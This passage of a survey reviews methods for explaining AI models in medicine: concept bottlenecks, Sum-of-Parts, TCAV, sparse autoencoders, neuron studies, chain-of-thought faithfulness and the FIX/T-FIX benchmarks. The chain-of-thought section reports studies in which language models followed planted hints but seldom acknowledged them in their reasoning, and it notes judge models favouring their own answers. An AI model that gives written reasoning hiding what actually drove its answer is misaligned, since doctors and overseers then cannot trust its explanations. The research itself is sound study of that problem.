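where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The score Ĉᵢ leaks if it reveals more about the label Y than the true concept Cᵢ does. A leaky score of 0.9 can no longer be taken as a 90 percent probability that the concept is present, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage in which the concept labels are shuffled among the training images, so that they no longer relate to the images or the answers, and the model is retrained. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then drop to chance accuracy, so higher accuracy indicates leakage. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but an established design that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly.

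A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts, though. One of the four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored almost zero because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image.

Leakage can also make corrections reduce accuracy because, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains, overwriting a score removes the extra information along with the mistake. Koh and colleagues had seen a similar effect when training gave the concepts too little weight. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

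One remedy for leakage is to round every score to yes or no before f receives it. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles, but leakage can supply the missing information. Training can penalise the model's errors when every concept is set to its true value, which keeps corrections to the concepts useful despite the leakage.

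This is a good defence of leakage as a way to improve accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga also claims that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete. That seems wrong for a strict bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts. Its predictions depend only on those concepts, so the concepts explain them completely, even when the predictions are poor.

Neither kind of bottleneck explains how g computes the concepts. Because g is an ordinary network, it could detect "bone spur" partly from a hospital tag, so someone has to check that the concept scores mean what their names suggest. Concepts are also useful for finding groups of cases where a model fails, as a later section describes, and that use requires the same check.

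### Why single features are not enough

A self-attributing model needs no list of concepts. Its prediction is a weighted sum of contributions, each computed from a known part of the input:

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) · h(x_Gᵢ)

Here Gᵢ is a group of features, h(x_Gᵢ) is the output when the model receives only that group, and θᵢ(x) is the group's weight. An additive model is a special case with fixed weights and groups of one or two features.

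Groups of one feature are the easiest to understand, but You and colleagues prove that they cannot account for features that work together. The simplest case is the two drugs from the previous section, which cause a side effect only in combination. We write a₁ and a₂ for the drugs' contributions for a patient who takes both. Starting from a patient who takes neither, we add drugs and compare the true change with the change that the contributions imply.

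| Drugs added | True change | Error with single features | Error with one group of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 | \|a₁\| | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | \|a₂\| | 0 |
| Both | 1 | \|1 − a₁ − a₂\| | 0 |

The absolute values of several numbers never add up to less than the absolute value of their sum. Therefore

|a₁| + |a₂| + |1 − a₁ − a₂| ≥ |a₁ + a₂ + 1 − a₁ − a₂| = 1

Splitting the credit equally between the two drugs gives errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Giving neither drug credit gives errors of 0, 0 and 1. No assignment of credit to the individual drugs brings the total error below 1. A single group containing both drugs, with a contribution of 1, makes no error because it counts only when both are present.

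For an additive model with only single-feature terms, these errors are wrong predictions, which is why the pneumonia model also had terms for pairs of features. But if the weights can change with the input, a model can give the right answer for every patient and still have contributions that fail the test in the table. The bound then limits how good the explanation can be, and does not by itself show that the model must be inaccurate.

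You et al. calculated the smallest possible total error for up to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to the results. They conjecture that the growth continues. The total grows because it covers every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. For a side effect that requires 20 drugs at once, the curve puts the total error from removing drugs at about 185,000, spread over more than a million subsets. The average error per subset is about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for two drugs.

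The positive result, which is more useful, is that m groups are enough for zero error if a function is a sum of m polynomial parts, each depending on its own group of features. The theorem does not show how to find these groups or limit their size, so a model with one group containing the whole image would satisfy the definition while explaining nothing. The hard part is finding small groups that still support accurate predictions.

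### How Sum-of-Parts chooses its groups

Sum-of-Parts, the method that You and colleagues built on this theory, turns an existing network into a self-attributing model in three steps.

1. A group generator examines the whole input and scores its features once for each group. Each group keeps the top 20 percent, which for an ImageNet-S photograph is about 39 of 196 patches. A patch is either in a group or out of it, since a faint copy of an excluded patch could still pass information on.
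2. The existing network, called the backbone, runs on each group separately with everything else blanked out. This produces the outputs y₁, …, y_m. Training leaves the backbone frozen.
3. A group selector gives each group a weight cᵢ. It uses a function that sets many weights to exactly zero, so that a person has fewer groups to look at.

The prediction is c₁y₁ + … + c_m y_m. The generator and selector learn from the final labels alone, so nobody has to mark the correct groups.

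You et al. compared the method with other self-attributing models and with post-hoc methods they had converted into such models. To convert SHAP, for example, they kept the 20 percent of patches with the highest SHAP scores and ran the backbone on those alone. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Task | Unmodified backbone | Sum-of-Parts | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, photographs (error rate) | 0.097 | 0.267 | 0.306 (SHAP) |
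| CosmoGrid, simulated maps of cosmic matter (mean squared error) | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 (SHAP) |
| MultiRC, questions about a text (error rate) | 0.318 | 0.366 | 0.366 (RISE) |

Sum-of-Parts has the lowest error on both image tasks and ties for the lowest on the text task. But it misclassifies nearly three times as many photographs as the backbone it was built from, and few hospitals would accept that much extra error to get an explanation.

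Sum-of-Parts' lead over SHAP is also partly due to the set-up. The converted methods had one group each, while Sum-of-Parts had up to 20, which together can cover far more of the image. Its accuracy levelled off at five groups, and its error was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five. This implies an error of about 0.33 with two groups, which is worse than SHAP's with one.

The groups matched the objects in the photographs better than those of any other method. Their overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.51 for the next-best method. Paid participants also saw the groups for four possible classes and guessed which class the model had predicted, but the margins of error were too wide to tell whether these groups helped them more than those of other methods. On the cosmic maps, the groups often corresponded to voids and clusters of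 matter, and a later section covers what cosmologists can conclude from that.

Another worry is that the generator does the classifying itself and passes its answer on through the shapes of the groups. If it always chose the top-left corner for cats, the shape alone would reveal the class, and the contributions would mean little. To test for this, You and colleagues trained separate networks, called probes, to guess the class from the outlines of the groups without seeing the image. On the Sum-of-Parts groups, a convolutional probe was right 0.10 percent of the time, exactly chance for 1,000 classes. The same kind of probe reached 13.40 percent for one converted method. A simpler linear probe reached 2.62 percent on the Sum-of-Parts groups, about 26 times chance, so the shapes carry some information about the class, though far too little to account for the model's accuracy.

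Sum-of-Parts also needs 20 runs of the backbone, or forward passes, for every prediction, because the explanation is part of the calculation. LIME and SHAP used the same number in the comparison, but a hospital could choose to run them only when a doctor asked for an explanation. Using five groups in Sum-of-Parts would cut the number of runs to a quarter with little loss of accuracy.

### What stays hidden inside a group

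You et al. describe self-attributing models as faithful by construction. This is true of the final sum, since the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. The same is true of every such model, including the one that misclassified 87 percent of the photographs.

The sum explains only the last step. A black-box network still computes each yᵢ, and the sum doesn't show how the network combined the 39 patches it received. Rudin's criticism of heat maps therefore applies within each group too. On a hand X-ray, a radiologist might learn that a group covering the wrist contributed most of the predicted age, but not whether the network responded to the growth plates or to the brightness of the film.

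The generator is a black box too, and its input is the whole image. Suppose the X-ray has a hospital tag in the corner and no group includes it. The backbone made its predictions without the tag, but the tag may have changed which patches the generator selected. To find out whether the tag affected the result, someone still has to cover it and run the entire model again.

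## Internal features and written reasoning as explanations

To find out how a network combined the patches in a group, someone has to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between the input and the output. A large model has too many to read one by one, so researchers look for patterns in them that match ideas people already have. Large language models can also write out reasons for their answers, which a doctor can read without access to the network.

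### Testing for a concept that an expert names

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues at Google published in 2018, starts from a concept that the user chooses. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a network for eye photographs relies on microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. The doctor collects some photographs that show them and some random ones. TCAV records one layer's activations for each photograph and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest is the concept vector v. For a new photograph x, the method computes

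S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for one diagnosis. S(x) is positive if moving the activations slightly towards the concept raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of photographs with the diagnosis for which S(x) is positive. Users repeat the procedure with random photographs in place of the concept, and discard any concept that scores no differently from the random sets.

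Kim and colleagues tried this on a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. The method gave a sign of more advanced disease a high score for the mild grade, so an eye specialist had a specific error to correct.

TCAV needs far fewer labels than a concept bottleneck, and it works on a network that is already trained. But the vector captures whatever separates the two sets of photographs. If one clinic's camera took most of the photographs with microaneurysms, the vector may partly represent the camera. The method also tests only the concepts for which somebody thought to collect examples.

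### Sparse autoencoders and a medical search engine

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for concepts that nobody named in advance. Anthropic (2023) judged individual neurons, the units that each produce a single activation, unsuitable for this because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons.

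An SAE is a small second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It converts a list of activations a into a much longer list z, and then tries to rebuild a from z:

z = TopK( W(a − b) + c )

â = Vz + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training chooses W, V, b and c to minimise the average of ‖a − â‖². Because only k entries are available for each input, the SAE does best if each entry stands for a pattern that recurs often. Researchers call these entries features, but "internal feature" is clearer because they are not pieces of the input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million internal features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

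Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, applied the method to medical search at the health company Doctolib. One search system they studied turns each question and passage into a list of 1,024 numbers and returns the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Their SAE converts each list into 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active for any one list. They trained it on CURE, a collection of clinical questions and passages, with an extra loss term that pulls a question's features towards those of relevant passages.

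The search then ranks passages by the internal features themselves, so a person can read each ranking as a sum:

similarity = Σᵢ qᵢdᵢ

where qᵢ and dᵢ are the scaled strengths of feature i in the question and the passage. One test question asked what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids. The passage with the answer came 23rd, while a passage about acne patients came fourth. The acne passage did better on the features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", all words it repeats. Its strength on "infant health" was zero, so the age of the patients contributed nothing to its rank. A developer can see from this which concepts outweighed the right answer, though not how the original network produced the 1,024 numbers.

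A language model wrote each feature's label after reading the texts that activated the feature most strongly and two that did not activate it. To test a label, Bouchacourt and Brison gave it to a language model and asked whether the feature would be active on new texts. The predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the truth on CURE and 0.23 to 0.33 on five other medical collections. Predictions from a plain list of each feature's most distinctive words were about as good. Five clinicians did much better, and their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. However, the features they saw came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so their result does not show how well a typical label would do.

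On a 100-point measure of search quality, the SAE raised the score on CURE from 53.1 to 57.1 but lowered it from 77.2 to 68.8 on MIRIAD, a collection it had not trained on. The gain on CURE came mostly from training on relevance labels, since a version with the same training but no limit on active features scored 61.9. Limiting active features to make the search readable therefore lowered the CURE score by about five points.

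### What counts as evidence about a network's internals

In most networks, internal features feed into further layers, so the output is not a simple sum of their contributions. Researchers therefore test a feature by intervening on it. They set it to zero or to a high value, convert the feature values back into activations and run the rest of the network. If raising a feature labelled "sepsis" makes the model diagnose sepsis more often, that is some evidence for the label.

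People also use such interventions to control models, but Orgad and colleagues point to AxBench, a benchmark on which the simpler methods of prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. This is a good reason not to choose an SAE for control. It matters less for explanation, because a prompt that changes an answer does not show how the model computed it.

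These methods can also find meaning where there is none, which is a more serious problem for explanation. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found areas of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem, since SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Some saliency maps failed a similar test in 2018. A label can therefore predict when a feature is active even if the network has learned nothing.

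*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to set out what evidence a claim about a model's internals needs. If the "sepsis" feature is active on the records of septic patients, this association shows that the layer contains information about sepsis, but not that the model uses it. If switching the feature off also lowers the rate of sepsis diagnoses across a set of records, this intervention supports a claim about the average effect on records like those. A clinician would want to know whether the model would still have diagnosed sepsis in a particular patient without the feature. Average effects cannot establish this stronger, counterfactual claim.

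In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper shows an average effect and concludes that a component "encodes" a concept. The count is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes".

They also stress that the evidence often fits several explanations. Different sets of internal features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so finding one set does not show that the network itself uses those features. Even if a component can change an output, the network may not need it, because another component may do the same job.

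Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic when the change is precisely defined. Anyone with access to a network can rerun it on the same patient record with one internal value changed, whereas a hospital cannot repeat a patient's treatment under identical conditions. It is harder to show that the value represents sepsis rather than something that usually accompanies it.

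### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata describes the new audits as preliminary and notes that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included.

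In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that neurons looked confusing because earlier researchers mostly studied what activates them. Shone and Dunlap instead studied what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the Gospel author's name and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

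Neurons have an advantage over SAEs because they are part of the model, whereas an SAE is a second network that might introduce patterns of its own. Descriptions of neurons still need testing, however. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The predictions were 95 percent accurate, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to rule out for a neuron that responds to, say, mentions of Colorado.

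Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they targeted raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models to see how this changes with size. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same rise in loss, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token (a word or part of a word) grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. No clinician could read that many neurons, even if each had a clear meaning, so somebody would still have to choose which to show.

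For some purposes, reading a model's internals is also less effective than training a classifier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Why written reasoning can differ from what determined the answer

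A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The model computes each token from all the text so far, including the question. The question can therefore determine the answer directly, whatever the reasoning contains, although readers will naturally assume that the answer came from the reasoning. Training that rewards correct answers and convincing text does not require the model to use its reasoning to reach the answer.

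Evidence from models' activations supports this concern. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used a model's activations to predict whether a planted hint would influence its answer. Predictions made before the model wrote any reasoning were as good as those of a language model that read the entire chain of reasoning.

Planting a hint is also the most common way to test faithfulness. A researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer, the suggestion caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that models' explanations mentioned a hint they had used in well under 20 percent of cases. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct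 answers improved faithfulness at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a medical version on 100 exam questions. They added a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
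| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The hint was blunt, and a model might reasonably defer to a user who seems to know the answer. Failing to mention the hint is harder to excuse, because a doctor who includes a suspected diagnosis in the question could get back an explanation that seems to confirm the diagnosis independently. All three models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for the stronger models that have since replaced them.

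### Editing the reasoning and the question

Another kind of test removes part of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one step at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for about 10 percent of the steps. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is weak because each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly when steps were missing. The 10 percent figure may also understate how much the answers depend on the reasoning, because if two steps contain the same fact, removing either one alone will have no effect.

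Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, also edited the questions by changing a patient's age or sex, negating a finding, or swapping words such as "acute" and "chronic". They then checked whether the new detail appeared in the reasoning and whether the answer changed. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning omitted the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9 percent of cases. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. A small Llama model still discussed the acute form in its reasoning and gave the same answer.

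The 72.9 percent figure is less worrying than it looks, because an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. Good reasoning can also leave out a detail that does not matter. A low rate is not necessarily a good sign either. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26 percent, but it answered only 24 percent of the questions correctly and often changed its answers after edits.

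Other results from Xu and colleagues are more convincing. Accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the models' reasoning and when they didn't ask for any, so the models evidently did not need it for these questions. Most of the models were small, and exam questions often test recall, so the finding may not extend to harder cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

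Even so, the tests do not all measure the same thing. Some researchers edit the text of the reasoning, while others remove the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights and check whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that the two approaches are related but asymmetric, so a model trained to do well on one will not necessarily do equally well on the other. In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no study that measures how far a model's written reasoning diverges from its internal computation. The T-FIX benchmark, described in the next section, addresses the separate question of whether a specialist would accept the written reasons.

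### Running the reasoning as a program

One fix is to design the system so that its answer must depend on the written reasoning. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu, Wong and colleagues introduced in 2023, the language model translates the question into a program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. For a child who weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, the program would set the weight to 20 and the dose per kilogram to 15, multiply them and return 300 mg. A hint can change this answer only by changing a line of the program, where a reader could find it. Lyu and colleagues reported better accuracy than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks.

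The guarantee covers only the execution. If the model writes 10 instead of 15, the program will faithfully compute the wrong dose and will not show why the model chose 10. Self-attributing models have the same limitation, since their final sum is exact but a black box computes its parts. Many clinical judgements are also hard to write as a program.

### What ARES certifies

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, whether each step follows from what came before. Its method, ARES, is designed to handle errors that spread to later steps. Suppose the record gives the child's weight as 20 kg, but step 1 miscopies it as 30 kg, and step 2 concludes that the dose is 450 mg. Step 2 follows from step 1, so a checker that accepts all earlier steps as premises may approve it.

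ARES needs a checker, usually a language model, that estimates the probability E(P, H) that premises P support a claim H. It then processes the whole chain many times:

1. It includes each starting fact with a probability that the user supplies.
2. It asks the checker how strongly the included claims support the next step, and records the answer.
3. It adds that step to the premises with the same probability, and moves on to the following step.

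A step's score is the average of its recorded answers. Suppose the checker gives step 1 a probability of 0.1, so step 1 is included among the premises in about a tenth of the runs. If step 2 is fully supported when step 1 is included and unsupported otherwise, its score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and ARES flags both steps.

An exact score would require every combination of premises, and their number doubles with each claim, so ARES relies on a sample. For a chain with m steps, the theorem states that if the number of runs N satisfies

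N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of its exact value. For ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 300 runs, or 3,000 questions to the checker.

The certificate therefore covers only the sampling error. The exact value is the score that this checker would give with unlimited runs, so a checker that approves bad medical inferences will produce high scores with a valid certificate. ARES also assumes that the starting facts are correct. If the record lists the wrong weight, every step can score well and the dose will still be wrong. Methods that bound the rate of false claims in an answer need known correct answers for calibration, as a later section explains.

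ARES is most useful for long chains of reasoning. On very long synthetic chains, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 90.3 percent, 27.6 points above the alternatives. On PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning errors, it did no better than asking a language model to judge the entire chain at once. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, ARES scored 64.0 percent and the single judgment scored 64.3 percent. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 63.6 percent and the single judgment 67.5 percent.

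ARES also does not test faithfulness. A model could take the right answer from a hint and then write a flawless derivation. Every step would correctly receive a high score, even though the derivation played no part in producing the answer.

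## Measuring whether an explanation matches expert reasoning

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be useless to a specialist. Surgeons removing a gallbladder decide where it is safe to cut by locating the gallbladder, the liver and nearby structures. A heat map might correctly identify the pixels that determined a model's output without showing which organs those pixels belong to. Expert alignment is the degree to which an explanation uses the evidence and concepts that specialists consider relevant to the task.

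An explanation can be faithful to a model without matching expert reasoning. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a network to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then extracted passages to explain its predictions. The passages scored well on faithfulness tests, which delete either the extracted text or everything else and measure how the prediction changes. But they differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave. The comparison with experts covered only ten cases.

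### Scoring groups of features

In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) propose a score for explanations that consist of groups of features, such as regions of an image. For each of six datasets, they worked with specialists to define a function, ExpertAlign, that rates a group g between 0 and 1. Each feature gets the average rating of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The FIX score is the average over all d features:

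FIXScore = (1/d) Σᵢ [ average of ExpertAlign(g, x) over the groups g that contain feature i ]

For gallbladder surgery, surgeons had outlined the organs in 1,015 images. A group's rating is its overlap with the organ it matches best:

ExpertAlign(g, x) = max over organs o: |g ∩ o| / |g ∪ o|

The same formula applies to chest X-rays, but a pretrained network drew the outlines because Jin and colleagues found no dataset with both diagnoses and outlines. For the other four tasks, they wrote a formula for what specialists look for. Cosmologists, for example, look for dense clusters and large, nearly empty voids in maps of cosmic matter, so a group rates highly if it is almost entirely one or the other.

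The benchmark tests common ways of dividing an input into groups, and most did poorly. On the cosmic maps, all but one of the methods scored within 0.01 of randomly chosen groups, and the exception did much worse. On the surgical images, the best method was the Segment Anything Model, a large network trained to outline objects, which scored 0.364. Treating the whole image as a single group scored higher, at 0.465, even though that gives a surgeon no information.

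The formula explains this odd result. Suppose the liver fills 45 percent of an image and the gallbladder 15 percent. A method that outlines only the gallbladder, perfectly, gets full credit for 15 percent of the pixels, so it scores 0.15. A method that treats the whole image as one group overlaps with the liver by 0.45, and every pixel receives that rating, so it scores 0.45. The FIX score therefore depends heavily on how much of the image the groups cover, and a higher score does not always mean a more useful explanation.

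The score also does not measure faithfulness. Some of the methods, such as cutting an image into square patches, do not use the model at all. They only provide units that someone could use to express an explanation.

### Scoring written explanations

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to explanations that language models write. Specialists approve a list of criteria for each task, and a language model acting as judge then scores any new explanation in four steps:

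1. It splits the explanation into atomic claims, each containing one fact, and merges repetitions.
2. It removes claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to, and labels each group's match with that criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It gives each claim the highest score among its groups, or 0 if it has none, and averages over all n original claims, including the removed ones.

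The resulting formula is

T-FIXscore = (1/n) Σᵢ max over criteria k related to claim i: ExpertAlign(k)

The grouping came from the specialists, who objected to an early version that scored every claim separately. Some medical criteria depend on several facts together. For example, one of the nine criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires at least two signs of inflammation from a list called SIRS, which includes a temperature above 38°C and a heart rate above 90 beats per minute.

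Suppose a model predicts a high risk of sepsis for a 72-year-old and gives four reasons.

| Claim | Related criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's advanced age raises the risk | Aged 65 or over; partial, because the claim gives no age | 0.5 |
| The temperature is 38.9°C | Two or more SIRS signs; complete together with the heart rate | 1 |
| The heart rate is 112 | Two or more SIRS signs; complete together with the temperature | 1 |
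| The patient looks distressed | Removed, because the record does not mention it | 0 |

The score is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. The heart rate might also partially match a criterion about the ratio of heart rate to blood pressure, but taking the maximum discards this weaker match.

This formula does not penalize omissions. If the record also showed a dangerously high lactate level, another of the nine criteria, an explanation that left it out would still score 0.625. Deleting the claims about age and distress would raise the score to 1. An explanation with a high score therefore contains mostly relevant claims, but it could still leave out the most important evidence.

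### High scores for wrong answers

Havaldar and colleagues applied the method to seven tasks with 100 cases each. In January 2026 they tested six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with four prompting strategies. In the simplest, they requested an answer and an explanation. In the others, they told the model to reason step by step, question itself, or break the problem into subquestions. GPT-5-mini was the judge. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores over all combinations of model and prompt.

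| Task | Lowest | Highest | Model with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.63 | 0.91 | GPT-5.2-Pro |
| Type of astronomical object from its changing brightness | 0.54 | 0.89 | GPT-5-mini |
| Politeness of a message | 0.64 | 0.90 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Emotion in a Reddit comment | 0.66 | 0.92 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Safe and unsafe areas in gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
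| Cardiac arrest within five minutes | 0.22 | 0.68 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Sepsis within 12 hours | 0.30 | 0.56 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Scores were high in cosmology and psychology and lowest for the two tasks of predicting a patient's decline. More elaborate prompts did not reliably help. Asking a model to question itself lowered the score in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and task, perhaps because the model then added claims that matched no criterion. The scores describe models available at the start of 2026, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

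Explanation scores were not consistently correlated with accuracy. With 100 cases per task, the study had an 86 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52 percent chance of detecting one of 0.2, so a weak correlation may exist. In the astronomical task, models identified between 4 and 24 percent of the objects correctly, yet their explanations scored 0.54 or more. A model can describe a rapid rise in brightness and a slow decline, both of which astronomers look for in a supernova, and still name the wrong type of object. A specialist who trusted answers in this task because their explanations matched expert reasoning would usually be misled.

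The low sepsis scores may partly reflect the criteria. All nine describe signs of high risk, but half of the 100 patients were not at high risk. For a patient in that half, a good explanation might be that lactate and blood pressure are normal. The judge must label a claim "none" if it contradicts a criterion, so this explanation could score 0. The cardiac arrest criteria are similarly one-sided. Scoring high-risk and low-risk patients separately would show how much this matters.

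Another sepsis criterion comes close to rewarding a shortcut. It counts early antibiotics or blood cultures as evidence because they show that a clinician suspects serious infection. But the dataset labels patients as high risk only if staff drew a blood culture or gave antibiotics for at least two hours. A model could therefore score well on both accuracy and alignment by detecting what clinicians already suspected, much as a model can detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it.

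### Who wrote the criteria, and who applies them

Havaldar and colleagues saved the specialists' time by having an OpenAI research tool draft the criteria from published literature. Ten specialists, five of them in medicine, then reviewed the drafts and left about 90 percent of the criteria unchanged. This may mean the drafts were good, but people also tend to accept a plausible list even when they might have written a different one.

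Two other studies give some reason for concern about criteria written by models. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models choosing the better of two answers to general questions were 27 percentage points more accurate with criteria written by people than with criteria written by models. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' criteria were broadly sensible but usually generic. In both studies, the models wrote criteria for individual questions and no specialist corrected them, so the problem is probably smaller in T-FIX.

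The judge also needs checking, so the specialists trained six PhD students in machine learning, all authors of the paper, who then reviewed its work on 35 explanations. The students rated its alignment labels 92 percent accurate, counting borderline labels as half right. They agreed only modestly with one another, with a kappa of about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for sepsis, at 0.35. The specialists also reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the labels, though the sepsis experts warned that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than fixed scores allow.

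Changing the judge can change the ranking. On gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro ranked last of the six models with GPT-5-mini as judge and first with the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This result suggests that small differences between models mean little, although Havaldar and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the choice of judge. GPT-5-mini also scored its own explanations and those of a related model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may overlook errors that its whole model family tends to make.

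In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared newer judges with 149 physicians, who rated answers to clinical questions in their own specialties. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated with the physicians' at −0.20, compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These judges compared whole answers, while the judge in T-FIX has the narrower task of matching claims to a written criterion, which should leave less room for favouritism.

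Physicians also disagree with one another, so a judge cannot always match all of them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.47 to 0.71 between models and physicians on complex reasoning, and 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because it may be reliable on some criteria but not others. The T-FIX review covered 211 claims across all seven tasks, which is too few for such a check.

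### Correct reasons that nobody expected

Even a perfect judge would give 0 to a claim that matches no criterion, so a correct but unfamiliar reason scores the same as an invented one. This is a serious drawback in science, where an unfamiliar reason may be a discovery. Orgad and colleagues cite a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and used them to teach grandmasters. Those concepts would have scored 0 against criteria that grandmasters had written beforehand. Users of T-FIX can add criteria, but someone must first recognise that the new reason is sound.

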